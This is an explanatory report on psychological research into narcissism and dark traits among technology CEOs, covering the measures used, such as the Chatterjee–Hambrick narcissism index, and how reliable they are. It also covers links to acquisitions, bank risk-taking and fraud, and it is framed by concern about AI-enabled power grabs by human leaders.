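# Personality, ambition and selection effects among technology founders and CEOs

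## The question, the traits and how they are measured

Research on the personality of technology founders and chief executives examines whether they are unusually narcissistic, ruthless or willing to take risks, and whether competition between companies favours people with these traits. Management scholars, psychologists and economists have each studied parts of this question, mostly to explain business matters such as acquisitions, accounting fraud and which startups raise money. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have since taken up this research because they are concerned about coups. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, but these writers expect advanced AI to do the conspirators' work, which would make the character of the few people who control the AI matter a great deal. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, names leaders of frontier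 AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage such a coup.

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to take control of a state or society without legitimate authority. The term does not cover winning a boardroom fight or lobbying hard for a convenient law. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a problem profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme outcome as control of "whole economies, militaries, and governments". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a power grab could begin on a smaller scale, with an executive and a few trusted researchers having unrestricted, unsupervised access to their company's next system.

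### The inference and its four links

The argument from the personality of technology leaders to the risk of a power grab has four links:

1. Certain traits, such as narcissism and callousness, are more common among founders and CEOs than among people in general.
2. Competition selects for these traits, because people who have them are likelier to start companies, attract money and stay in charge.
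3. The people who lead frontier AI developers have these traits.
4. People who have these traits are likelier than others to attempt a power grab when they have the means.

Any of these can be true while another is false. Success could have made founders more narcissistic than average, with no selection at all. Even if the average among founders is high, we could not infer from it what any particular founder is like. And there is no record of technology executives attempting power grabs, so the evidence for the fourth link has to come from lesser misconduct or from other kinds of leader.

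*What is malevolence?*, a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two ways to estimate how many powerful people have dangerous traits. One is to assess powerful people directly. The other is to start from the general population and adjust for whatever makes people with these traits likelier to seek, gain and keep power. The post uses the second, partly because discussing named individuals has political and social drawbacks. It also argues that there would be a real risk even if the people in control of transformative AI were only as malevolent as everyone else. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that malevolent people are likelier to gain power, but it gives no reason to worry more about technology executives than about anyone else who might hold the same power.

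### The traits

Narcissism combines an inflated self-view with entitlement and a need for admiration. Psychologists divide it into two forms, grandiose and vulnerable. Grandiose narcissists seek admiration, show off and dominate, while *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures* describes vulnerable narcissists as anxious, withdrawn and hypersensitive. Both feel important and entitled. The systematic review *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* reports that, in the general population, a person's score on one form poorly predicts their score on the other, and that very grandiose people may swing between the two states. Research on executives deals mainly with the grandiose form.

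Psychopathy is callousness together with weak restraint. *On the (number of) aversive traits* (2023) calls these two parts meanness and disinhibition, and treats only meanness as aversive in itself. The distinction matters when predicting who reaches the top of a company, because impulsive people with no long-term plans tend to wreck their own careers. Callousness and recklessness tend to go together, which *What is malevolence?* describes as somewhat reassuring.

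Machiavellianism is calculated manipulation, usually with a cynical view of other people. Machiavellians plan ahead, whereas psychopaths act on impulse. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) points out that the older questionnaires for the two traits arguably do not distinguish them well.

Researchers call narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism the dark triad. The three overlap enough that some psychologists propose a common core, the dark factor or D, by analogy with the general factor of intelligence. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) defines it as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility at others' expense, "accompanied by beliefs that serve as justifications". Utility here can mean money, status or pleasure. The person may hardly notice the harm, notice it and not care, or enjoy it. Almost any belief that excuses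 the harm can serve as a justification, such as that one deserves more than others, that the world is a jungle, or that stupid people deserve what they get.

Not everyone accepts that D is a new discovery. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) reports a rival view that low honesty–humility or low agreeableness, both long-established dimensions of ordinary personality, better explains the common core. More important for this report, the evidence is fairly consistent that narcissism fits the core least well. In *Selective Similarity Preference* (2026), Machiavellianism, psychopathy and the dark core correlated strongly with one another, and narcissism only moderately with the rest. Moshagen and colleagues drew their narcissism items chiefly from its antagonistic side, which involves putting others down, and left out most of the outgoing self-promotion. A showy,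 self-admiring chief executive could therefore have a fairly ordinary D score. This is a problem for the four-link inference, because the dark trait researchers have studied most in CEOs is narcissism, while a power grab would seem to require ruthlessness.

### Traits and diagnoses

These traits all vary by degree, and nearly everyone has some of each. A clinical diagnosis sets a threshold and usually adds further conditions. The American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least five of nine criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, including fantasies of unlimited success, a need for excessive admiration and a lack of empathy. *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?* (Tayan) reprints the list. Clinicians also look for distress or impairment. Someone whose narcissism has brought wealth and a loyal staff may have neither, and could score very high on a questionnaire without having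 the disorder. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) therefore covers only what psychologists call subclinical narcissism.

The threshold for classifying someone as a psychopath is partly a matter of convention. On the standard checklist it is usually 30 points out of 40, but Scandinavian researchers have used 25, as *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* explains. A man who scored 27 would therefore count as a psychopath only under the lower threshold. Machiavellianism has no corresponding diagnosis, as *The Nexus of the Dark Triad Personality Traits With Cyberbullying* notes.

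### Ambition, power, confidence and risk

Ambition, love of power, overconfidence and a taste for risk are different traits, though popular accounts of founders often treat them as one and call it narcissism. Ambition is a strong wish to achieve or to rise, and ambitious people can want different things once they reach the top. Mahadevan and Jordan distinguish between power (control of resources), dominance (influence through coercion) and status (deference that others give freely out of respect). A founder who mainly wants respect might have more to lose by seizing a government than one who wants control. But the same person can want both. In two online samples of American adults, 591 people in all, Mahadevan and Jordan found that people high in any of the dark triad traits also wanted status more than others did.

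Overconfidence is a mistaken belief, in which people overrate their ability, their knowledge or their chance of success. Risk tolerance is a preference, a willingness to accept a chance of loss that one may have judged correctly. Suppose two founders each put their savings into a venture with one chance in ten of succeeding. One believes the odds are even, and the other knows the true odds and likes the bet anyway. A researcher who sees only the investment cannot tell which founder is overconfident and which is risk-tolerant. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* also distinguishes between how people perceive risks, how much risk they want and what they do.

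Confidence also overlaps with narcissism. A narcissist expects to do well, as a confident person does, but also feels superior to other people and entitled to special treatment. Tayan concedes that outsiders have difficulty telling the two apart in a chief executive. An inference from founders' personalities to how they use power must rely on the same trait at every step. Evidence that founders tolerate risk and that callous people abuse power does not show that founders are likely to abuse power.

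### Reading the numbers

Most of the studies report correlations, which run from −1 to +1, where zero means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship. Moshagen and colleagues, for example, showed participants three tedious word-search tasks and said they could skip them if they tossed a coin twice and got two heads. Nobody else saw the tosses. An honest player gets two heads a quarter of the time, so the researchers corrected for lucky players and found that D scores correlated 0.34 with cheating. Squaring 0.34 gives about 0.12, so the two measures share about 12 percent of their variation. If two traits each follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.34, a person in the upper half on one has about a 61 percent chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

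That is a weak basis for judging one person, but it is a good result by the standards of the field. Mahadevan and Jordan give 0.20 as the average effect in social and personality psychology. *Beyond the Pale* reports that the dark triad traits correlate with each other at between 0.25 and 0.50.

A standard deviation measures how far people typically lie from the average. The 281 people in Mahadevan and Jordan's first sample had an average age of 33 and a standard deviation of 12 years, so a 45-year-old participant was one standard deviation above the average. On a trait that follows a bell curve, about 16 percent of people lie more than one standard deviation above the average and about 2.3 percent lie more than two above it. A modest difference between two groups' averages can go with a large difference at the extremes. As a made-up example, suppose founders averaged half a standard deviation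 higher than the public on some trait, with the same spread. The average founder would outscore 69 percent of the public, and the two groups would overlap heavily. But 6.7 percent of founders would score more than two standard deviations above the public's average, nearly three times the share of the public that does.

A base rate is how common something is in a group. Suppose one person in 1,000 will commit a certain act, and a test flags 90 percent of those who will and 10 percent of those who won't. Among 10,000 people, the test flags nine of the ten who will commit the act and 999 of the 9,990 who won't, so fewer than 1 percent of the people it flags will commit the act.

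### The instruments

The most widely used questionnaire for narcissism is the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI). The full version has 40 pairs of statements, such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd", and respondents pick the one in each pair that fits them better. A cheerful extravert might well pick the first of these. *How Do People Conceptualize Narcissism and Narcissistic Individuals?* (2025) explains that the NPI's designers started from the psychiatric criteria for narcissistic personality disorder and that it targets the grandiose form of narcissism. Companies also have their own workplace tests. Grijalva and colleagues describe the Bold scale of the Hogan Development Survey, whose 14 items appear unlabeled in a longer test and include "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again".

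The Psychopathy Checklist is filled in by a rater instead of the person being assessed. The rater scores 20 items as absent, partly present or present, for a total between 0 and 40. Some items cover charm, lying and lack of remorse, and others cover an impulsive, irresponsible way of life. *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* reports that raters assessing offenders can do without an interview if they have comprehensive institutional files. Chief executives have no equivalent of the files that prisons keep on inmates. Critics also object that the checklist gives too much weight to criminal behaviour, which would make it likely to miss a callous person who has not broken the law.

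The D16 measures the dark factor with 16 statements, half of them worded so that agreement lowers the score ("It is hard for me to see someone suffering"), on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Moshagen and colleagues gave the items to 77 people twice, about five weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90, so the scores are stable over that interval. The cheating experiment is better evidence of construct validity, meaning that the questionnaire measures the trait it is named after.

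The choice of scale can change a finding considerably. In Mahadevan and Jordan's first sample, which completed an older Machiavellianism scale, the trait was only weakly associated with the wish for status (a correlation of about 0.16). In their second sample, which completed a newer scale with items about confidence and getting things done, the association was strong (about 0.48). Both correlations were calculated from their test statistics, with the wish to belong held constant.

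Researchers can also ask people who know the executive. In the summer of 2020, Tayan and three co-authors had 182 company directors rate 179 CEOs on a shortened NPI. Directors can watch a CEO make decisions for years, which most researchers cannot do. But they usually helped appoint the CEO, and they see the CEO mostly in the boardroom, where a CEO has good reason to behave well.

### Faking and refusal

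Many of these questions have an answer that obviously looks better. *Testing personality in student selection* (2025) cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 20 studies in which the same people took a personality test with both high and low stakes. Their scores were moderately more favourable when the stakes were high. Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, argue that faking a profile that suits a given job depends crucially on cognitive ability, which chief executives presumably have. According to *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, people low in honesty–humility report more faking in job interviews, but in its field study those who faked more did not do better as a result.

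*What is malevolence?* concludes that self-report is "pretty useless" for identifying the most malevolent people when much is at stake. That seems right for assessing individuals. Lying is less of a problem in anonymous surveys of large groups, where respondents gain little by it, though some will still flatter themselves. But the head of a well-known company has less reason than a student to trust a promise of anonymity, and more to lose if it fails.

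Many executives do not answer researchers. In a 2006 review, Cycyota and Harrison found that surveys of top managers had an average response rate of 32 percent, and that rates were falling. *Surveying the Upper Echelons* (2025) found that rates had largely stabilised in later studies. These figures cover executive surveys in general, and executives are presumably less willing to answer questions about their own callousness than about strategy. Those who agree may also differ in personality from those who decline. Tayan calls the need for a completed questionnaire prohibitive for many studies of CEOs. Researchers have therefore turned to unobtrusive measures, which estimate a trait from evidence that executives leave unintentionally, such as photographs, pay and signatures. The best known is the narcissism index that Chatterjee and Hambrick built for CEOs.

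## Estimating a CEO's narcissism from photographs, pay and signatures

Chatterjee and Hambrick introduced their narcissism index in *It's all about me* (2007), a study of 111 chief executives in the computer hardware and software industries between 1992 and 2004. According to the American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer*, they expected CEOs to refuse the NPI or give flattering answers, so they used documents that companies already publish. In *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, Cragun, Olsen and Wright identified five ways of measuring narcissism in CEOs, and 23 of the 42 articles they reviewed used the index or a slightly modified version of it.

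### How the index works

Chatterjee and Hambrick chose CEOs who had stayed in office for at least four years and scored each one on evidence from the second and third years. They used five indicators:

- **Photograph.** A CEO who appeared alone in the annual report, in a picture larger than half a page, got four points. A smaller picture of the CEO alone earned three, a picture with other executives two, and no picture one.
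- **Press releases.** They counted how often the company's press releases named the CEO, relative to the length of the releases.
- **Pronouns.** They counted how often the CEO said "I", "me", "my", "mine" or "myself" in interviews.
- **Relative cash pay.** They divided the CEO's salary and bonus by those of the second-highest-paid executive.
- **Relative non-cash pay.** They did the same for deferred income, stock grants and stock options.

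Chatterjee and Hambrick matched these indicators to themes in the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI). Someone who likes to look in the mirror, for example, would presumably also enjoy the visibility of a full-page portrait. In *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (2011), they write that earlier research and their own interviews with communications and pay consultants indicated that CEOs have considerable control over all the indicators, even though a communications department chooses the photograph and a board committee sets the pay.

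A photograph score and a pay ratio have different units, so the next step is to standardise them. The researcher subtracts the sample's average from the CEO's figure and divides the result by the sample's standard deviation. The index is the simple average of the standardised figures. Here is an invented CEO in an invented sample:

| Indicator | This CEO | Sample average | Standard deviation | Standardised |
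|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph points | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| Mentions per 1,000 words of press releases | 5 | 4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| "I" words per 100 words of interview | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Relative cash pay | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Relative non-cash pay | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

The five standardised figures add up to 3.0, so the CEO's score, which is their average, is 0.6. If the researcher leaves out pronouns, the other four add up to 4.0 and the score rises to 1.0. If the indicators correlate about as strongly as those in the original study, leaving out pronouns would move this CEO from roughly the 80th percentile of the sample to the 91st.

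Standardising makes the average score in any sample about zero, so the index only ranks CEOs against one another. Researchers cannot use it to test whether CEOs are more narcissistic than the public, which is the first step in the argument from personality to power grabs. They can use it to compare technology executives with bankers only if they score both groups in one sample.

Researchers can use the score to compare founders with hired managers in the same industry. In their 2011 sample of 152 hardware and software CEOs, Chatterjee and Hambrick tested whether a CEO's circumstances predicted the score, including whether the CEO had founded the company, how much of it the CEO owned and whether the CEO also chaired the board. Only being hired from outside the company made a significant difference, though a sample of this size could easily miss a modest difference between founders and other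 CEOs. The pay indicators may also work poorly for founders. A founder who owns a tenth of the company and draws a salary of one dollar would look very humble on relative cash pay.

### Variants and rivals

Researchers who say they use "the narcissism index" often calculate different things. In 2011 Chatterjee and Hambrick themselves dropped the pronoun indicators and changed the press-release indicator, dividing mentions of the CEO by mentions of the other top executives. Two later teams, Ingersoll and colleagues and Marquez-Illescas and colleagues, kept only the photograph and the two pay ratios. Buyl, Boone and Wade, who studied 92 CEOs of American banks, removed pay because it correlated negatively or not at all with their other indicators, and added the length of the CEO's biography and the number of signatures in the report. The index for a bank CEO and the index for a software CEO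 can therefore be based on almost entirely different evidence.

Chatterjee and Hambrick dropped pronouns because the count no longer moved with the other indicators. After the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on American corporate reporting, CEOs' interviews had become more formulaic and executives referred to themselves less. But pronouns were probably a poor measure of narcissism even before then. Carey and colleagues (2015) tested the popular belief that narcissists say "I" more than other people. Five laboratories collected speech and writing from 4,811 people in English and German, in private and public settings, and compared their pronouns with five measures of narcissism. The overall correlation was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04. In so large a sample, this is good evidence that the relationship is negligible, at least among ordinary people.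 Some researchers have nevertheless continued to count CEOs' pronouns, even in letters to shareholders, which the CEO may not have written.

Rijsenbilt and Commandeur (2013) built a longer score from 15 indicators, including awards, press coverage, lines in the CEO's biography, use of the corporate jet, several measures of pay, the number of titles the CEO holds, and the number and value of the company's acquisitions. More indicators usually make a score more reliable, but only if they measure the same thing, and some of these correlated at −0.40. Buchholz, Lopatta and Maas found a correlation of 0.53 between the long score and the five-indicator index for 436 CEOs, which is rather low for two scores that share several indicators. Because the long score counts acquisitions as a sign of narcissism, using it to show that narcissistic CEOs make more acquisitions would be circular.

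Signature size is the simplest of the unobtrusive measures. Ham, Seybert and Wang (2018) took CEOs' signatures from company documents, drew a rectangle around each one and divided its area by the number of letters in the name to adjust for name length. The method is easy to apply to thousands of executives, but people may sign large for reasons other than narcissism, such as status, habit or the space on the page.

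Rating videos of CEOs is closer to what a psychologist would do. Petrenko and colleagues (2016) had trained raters watch recordings of CEOs and fill in NPI items about them. The raters could consider how a CEO talked about colleagues or reacted to a question, which a count of photographs cannot capture. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with the narcissism index. The two measures shared about 16 percent of their variation, so many CEOs who rank high on one would rank near the middle on the other.

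### Do the indicators agree with one another?

If narcissism causes both large photographs and lopsided pay, CEOs who score high on one indicator should tend to score high on the others. Researchers summarise this agreement with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* standardised indicators with an average correlation of *r*,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

By convention, the lowest acceptable alpha is 0.70. In the 2007 study, pairs of indicators had correlations between 0.24 and 0.51, and alpha was 0.75, which implies an average correlation of about 0.38. The 2011 studies, which used four indicators, had alphas of 0.71 and 0.72.

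An alpha of 0.75 is adequate for comparing groups but leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. The standard error of an individual score is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of 1 − alpha, which here is half a standard deviation. For a CEO who scores one standard deviation above the average, the 95 percent range runs from about the average to about two standard deviations above it. That range covers only random error in the indicators, not the possibility that they measure something other than narcissism.

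Most later studies did not reach even this standard. Van Scotter (2020) reviewed 43 studies that measured CEO narcissism from archives, covering 14,956 CEOs. Only six studies, with 5.3 percent of the CEOs, reported alphas that met the minimum, and even these often had mixed results on other checks, such as whether the same CEO got a similar score at a later date. The other 37 had unacceptable reliability or reported no evidence of reliability. Ten studies did not report alpha, but Van Scotter calculated it for them and never got more than 0.58. Ten others combined several indicators without reporting reliability or how the indicators correlated. A further ten cited Chatterjee and Hambrick in support of their measure but used only one indicator, so there was no agreement between indicators to check.

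The six better studies were also smaller, averaging about 130 CEOs each, compared with about 380 in the rest. Coding photographs and press releases by hand takes time, and researchers with large samples may have settled for the data available in databases. Carelessness cannot be the whole explanation, because Van Scotter followed the data collection procedures carefully when trying to replicate the index and still did not get acceptable reliability in any of three samples of CEOs. The original result may partly reflect the industry and period that Chatterjee and Hambrick studied.

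### Do they measure narcissism?

Indicators can correlate with one another without measuring narcissism. A powerful CEO might have a large portrait, frequent mentions and high relative pay without being vain. In 1997, Hayward and Hambrick used relative cash pay to measure "self-importance" rather than narcissism, and treated it as one source of executive hubris.

Koch-Bayram and Biemann (2020) ran the most direct test by obtaining an index score and an NPI score for the same people. Since the heads of large companies would not take part, they built a simulation. They recruited 601 people from various occupations through an online labour market and asked them to imagine running one of the 500 largest American companies. Each participant chose a picture for the annual report from several offered by a head of public relations, and decided how large to print it. In a meeting with the compensation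 committee, participants set their own pay and that of the second-highest-paid executive. They also finished six press releases, choosing for each a quotation from the CEO, a quotation from someone else or a neutral paragraph. Koch-Bayram and Biemann left out pronouns, as most recent studies do. Afterwards the participants completed a 37-item NPI and other questionnaires.

The index correlated with the NPI at 0.26. The separate indicators had weaker correlations, at 0.19 for the picture, 0.16 for pay and 0.13 for press releases. The index also correlated at 0.17 with psychopathy and 0.15 with Machiavellianism, so it was not much more closely related to narcissism than to the rest of the dark triad. In a second study, of 97 managing directors and CEOs in Germany, a shorter version of the index correlated with the NPI at 0.15, which is not statistically significant. With so few people, the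 true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.05 and 0.34. The index shared about 7 percent of its variation with the NPI in the first study, and the shorter version shared about 2 percent in the second.

Koch-Bayram and Biemann also used the simulation to test whether a company's results change its CEO's score. Each of the 601 participants ran the company for three years, one each with good, middling and poor results, in random order. The average score was −0.08 after poor results, about zero after middling results and 0.08 after good ones, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between good and poor years. The researchers had expected this difference because people tend to credit themselves with success and blame failure on circumstances. After a good year, participants were more willing to fill the page with a portrait, take a larger share of the pay and supply the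 quotation.

This matters for any study that compares the index with company performance. If CEOs with high scores run more profitable companies, their narcissism might have helped the companies, or the profits might have encouraged ordinary people to promote themselves.

The German directors did the reverse, averaging 0.08 after poor results and −0.08 after good ones, as if they shared the credit for success and took the blame for failure. Koch-Bayram and Biemann suggest that German business culture or experience of leading teams might explain this, but say they are speculating. If the direction of the effect varies between countries or kinds of manager, one standard correction for performance can't remove the problem.

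### What defenders can reply

Defenders of the index have two sets of evidence from real CEOs, the first of which concerns stability. Chatterjee and Hambrick report that CEOs who moved from one company to another had very consistent scores, while successive CEOs of the same company did not. If the index mainly measured a company's publicity habits or the size of its pay gaps, we would expect the opposite. They also found that a company's return on assets before the CEO arrived, and its improvement early in the CEO's tenure, did not significantly predict the score. This is some evidence that company performance does not drive the score, at least for technology companies in those years.

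The second set of evidence comes from people who rated the CEOs. In the 2007 study, five securities analysts who specialised in technology read a very short definition of narcissism and rated 39 of the CEOs on a four-point scale. Their ratings agreed well with one another and correlated with the index at 0.82. Gerstner and colleagues (2013), Patel and Cooper (2014) and Zhu and Chen (2015) later ran similar checks:

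| Study | Raters | Material rated | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and Hambrick | 5 securities analysts | 39 CEOs | 0.82 |
| Gerstner and colleagues | 11 analysts | 16 CEOs | 0.73 |
| Patel and Cooper | 4 pairs of stock analysts | 10 CEOs per pair | 0.74 |
| Patel and Cooper | 4 pairs of clinical psychology researchers | 18 interview transcripts per pair | 0.70 |
| Zhu and Chen | 2 psychologists | 76 videos of 24 CEOs | 0.84 |

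These correlations are high, and small samples alone do not explain them. For the 39 CEOs in the original check, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.90, well above Petrenko's 0.40. It is harder to rule out that the ratings and the index reflect the same publicity. An analyst who follows a company has seen its annual reports, its press releases and probably its pay disclosures, and may call a CEO narcissistic because of the same portrait that scored four points on the index. This objection applies less to psychologists who watched interviews or read transcripts. Their results are the best evidence for the index, although Petrenko's raters also watched videos and agreed with it much less. Researchers may also have been less inclined to publish checks that failed.

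Defenders can fairly object to the simulation too. Choosing a silhouette for an imaginary annual report has no consequences, whereas a real CEO who demands three times a deputy's pay has to keep working with that deputy. The simulated index was also extremely unreliable, with an alpha of 0.17 among the 601 workers and −0.39 among the directors, and an unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The NPI's alpha was 0.91, so the corrected correlation for the workers is 0.26 divided by the square root of 0.17 × 0.91, or about 0.66. This is roughly how closely the indicators and the questionnaire would agree if neither contained random error. A well-built index for real CEOs could therefore do considerably better than 0.26. But the correction does not make the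 unreliable scores used in many published studies any more accurate, and it is meaningless when alpha is negative, as it was for the directors.

The ratings and the simulation may both be broadly right. The index, like the ratings by analysts and psychologists, is based on how a CEO appears in public, while the NPI is based on how people describe themselves. The index could then be a fair measure of public self-promotion but a poor one of entitlement or contempt for others, which seem more important for predicting how someone would use power. In the simulation, the three indicators correlated about equally with the NPI's items on exploitation and entitlement (0.22) and its items on leadership and authority (0.21).

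### Results that depend on the measure

Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová (2026, *Journal of Managerial Psychology*) pooled 124 studies of CEO narcissism from 2007 to 2025, five of them unpublished, and compared results by type of measure. Narcissism often had a weak or even negative relationship with company performance when CEOs described themselves, and a slightly positive one when other people rated the CEO. Unobtrusive measures, including the narcissism index and signature size, gave mixed results, and Honsová and colleagues think these measures may reflect something other than narcissism.

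In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company* (Prague University of Economics and Business), Honsová warns against concluding from the disagreement that narcissistic leaders help some companies and harm others, because the contradictions may arise simply from the lack of a measure that is both reliable and easy to obtain. *Measuring in the Dark*, an opinion piece on research into narcissism at work, likewise calls for more effort to validate the measures and find out whether they are comparable.

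Some of the differences probably come from who gets measured. CEOs who agree to fill in a questionnaire often run small companies; of the 97 German directors, 71 percent led firms with 50 employees or fewer. The index, however, requires the annual reports and pay disclosures of a listed corporation. Ratings can also be biased, because a rater who knows that a company has done well may see its CEO as grander and more self-assured. Separating these explanations would take a sample in which the same CEOs completed the NPI, were rated by people who did not know their companies' results, and had index scores from the same years.

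## What company records link to narcissistic CEOs: risk, acquisitions, fraud and lawsuits

Researchers have mostly used these scores to explain what companies do, including acquisitions, misleading accounts and lawsuits. These outcomes give some indication of how narcissistic leaders use their power.

### Acquisitions and spending

*It's all about me* studied 111 CEOs of hardware and software companies. Those with higher narcissism scores changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, and their results fluctuated more, but on average they performed no better or worse than other companies.

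In a 2011 follow-up, Chatterjee and Hambrick added up yearly company spending on acquisitions, research and capital equipment, all of which have uncertain returns, for 152 technology CEOs. After adjusting for company size, earlier spending and other differences, they found that narcissistic CEOs spent no more than the rest. Most CEOs spent more after a year of good shareholder returns and less after a bad one, while narcissistic CEOs changed their spending less in either direction. But praise in newspapers and business magazines was followed by higher spending mainly among the narcissistic CEOs.

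Chatterjee and Hambrick then studied the premium paid in 131 large acquisitions across a range of industries, meaning how far the purchase price exceeded the target's earlier market value. For CEOs without recent press praise, their model predicted a premium of 28 percent if the CEO was low in narcissism and 29 percent if high. After one highly favourable article, the predictions rose to 35 and 43 percent. For a target worth $1 billion, the increase would be $70 million for the less narcissistic CEO and $140 million for the more narcissistic one. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, because its coefficient was only about twice its standard error. They concluded that there is little evidence that "narcissists are pervasively extreme risk takers". They could not test how narcissists react to criticism, because fewer than 2 percent of the yearly press scores in the technology sample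 were negative.

A newer study of American manufacturers, which Jones described in *Driving change for self-aggrandisement* in February 2026, does not fit easily with the 2011 results. The researchers counted 415 acquisitions by 74 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found that narcissistic CEOs bought more companies when results exceeded the company's aspirations. CEOs with low narcissism scores avoided acquisitions in the same circumstances, according to Singapore Management University's *New study finds high-narcissism CEOs pursue more acquisitions*. In the 2011 study, narcissistic CEOs had reacted less to good results than other CEOs did. Both findings could be true if less narcissistic CEOs spent the extra money on research and equipment, which the 2011 study counted and the newer one did not, but that is only a guess.

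Extraversion may account for some of the acquisitions linked to narcissistic CEOs. In *The Acquisitive Nature of Extraverted CEOs*, Malhotra, Reus and colleagues estimated the extraversion of 2,381 CEOs from their unscripted speech and found that extraverts also made more and larger acquisitions. Grandiose narcissists tend to be extraverted, so a researcher who measures only narcissism could mistake an effect of extraversion for an effect of narcissism.

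### Banks and boards

Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019), in *CEO narcissism, risk-taking, and resilience*, followed 92 CEOs of American commercial banks from 2006 to 2014. Before the banking collapse of September 2008, banks with more narcissistic CEOs had riskier policies. According to Tilburg University's *Narcissistic CEOs at American banks took great risks* (2017), these banks invested more in high-risk derivatives and in off-balance-sheet items such as mortgage-backed securities. After the collapse, they took longer to return to their earlier performance, partly because of those policies.

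In the bank study, narcissism was more strongly associated with risk where the CEO held stock options, which gain value if the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero. The association was weaker where the board had knowledgeable outside directors. If these findings are right, the same person would do more damage at a badly governed bank than at a well-governed one.

The finding about recovery is less certain. O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman (2018) note in *See You in Court* that Patel and Cooper had reported the opposite four years earlier. In that study, companies with narcissistic CEOs suffered more in the crisis but performed better after it. Buyl and colleagues left pay out of their index, so the two teams may have measured somewhat different things.

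Boards may also be easier to sway than the bank study suggests. Tuggle, Borgholthaus, Harms and O'Brien (2024) analysed board transcripts from 88 public companies, with 197 CEOs over 20 years. They used software to measure emotional tone and scored narcissism from pay, photographs and mentions of the CEO's name. The Strategic Management Society reports that boards with narcissistic CEOs discussed risk in more positive terms, which led them to put more resources into risky strategies. A CEO who also chairs the board can decide who speaks and which outside experts attend. But directors may also sound positive because a plan is good, and it is hard to tell from a transcript whether the CEO talked them into it.

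Risk may not rise steadily with narcissism either. *Corporate risk and the humpback of CEO narcissism* reports that corporate risk-taking is about 12 percent higher under moderately narcissistic CEOs than under those with very low or very high scores. If so, this is a reason not to extrapolate from ordinary CEOs to extreme ones, who are the main concern of the argument about power grabs.

### Fraud and misleading accounts

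Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni (2024) observe in *Enhancing and Transcending the Self* that most research on corporate fraud concerns economic pressure and weak governance. This research tends to assume that executives in the same situation will react the same way.

Rijsenbilt (2011), in *CEO Narcissism*, instead compared executives with one another, using the 15-indicator score for 953 CEOs of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. CEOs with higher scores were more likely to face allegations of fraud in enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Rijsenbilt's explanation is that narcissists commit fraud to keep up appearances and retain their status.

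It is hard to establish that narcissism leads to fraud using a narcissism score that counts pay and formal power. A large bonus gives a CEO a motive to inflate profits, and power gives a CEO the opportunity, whether or not the CEO is narcissistic. Rijsenbilt also found that narcissistic CEOs had boards with less power to oppose them, but this may be partly a result of the score itself, which counts the CEO's power and so tends to be high where the board is weak.

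*CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ham, Lang and colleagues, 2017) has a better design, although it covers chief financial officers (CFOs) rather than CEOs. The researchers first ran an experiment in which each participant received a sum of money, told a partner how much it was, and shared it on that basis. Participants with larger signatures had higher NPI scores and misreported the sum by more. The researchers then measured the notarised signatures of about 500 CFOs. Companies whose CFOs had larger signatures tended to do more earnings management (using accounting choices or the timing of transactions to improve reported profit), recognise losses more slowly and have weaker internal controls. They were also more likely to have to correct accounts they had already published.

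The results held when Ham and colleagues compared successive CFOs of the same company, so a permanent feature of the company, such as its industry, can't explain them. They also held after the researchers allowed for the CEO's narcissism. The CFO's personality therefore seems to affect the quality of a company's accounts separately from the CEO's, and researchers who measure only the CEO may credit the wrong person. Much earnings management is legal, and a company may correct its accounts because of an honest mistake, so neither is proof of fraud.

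Evidence on insider trading is weaker. Smith School of Business' *When Narcissism is a CEO's Kryptonite* describes a study in which narcissistic CEOs opportunistically traded an additional 5.4 percentage points of their companies' stock. The researchers called a trade routine if the CEO had made the same type of trade in the same month for three years running, and opportunistic otherwise, so opportunistic trades were not necessarily illegal. They measured narcissism by how often CEOs used "I" rather than "we", although Carey and colleagues had found almost no relationship between saying "I" and narcissism.

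### Lawsuits

In 2010, O'Reilly and colleagues surveyed business school graduates who worked at 32 large American technology companies. The 250 who responded rated, from one to seven, how well adjectives such as "arrogant", "boastful" and "temperamental" described their CEO. The average CEO had about eight raters, and people rating the same CEO largely agreed. The researchers then counted the lawsuits against each company disclosed in its 2011 annual report, and measured how long each lawsuit had lasted.

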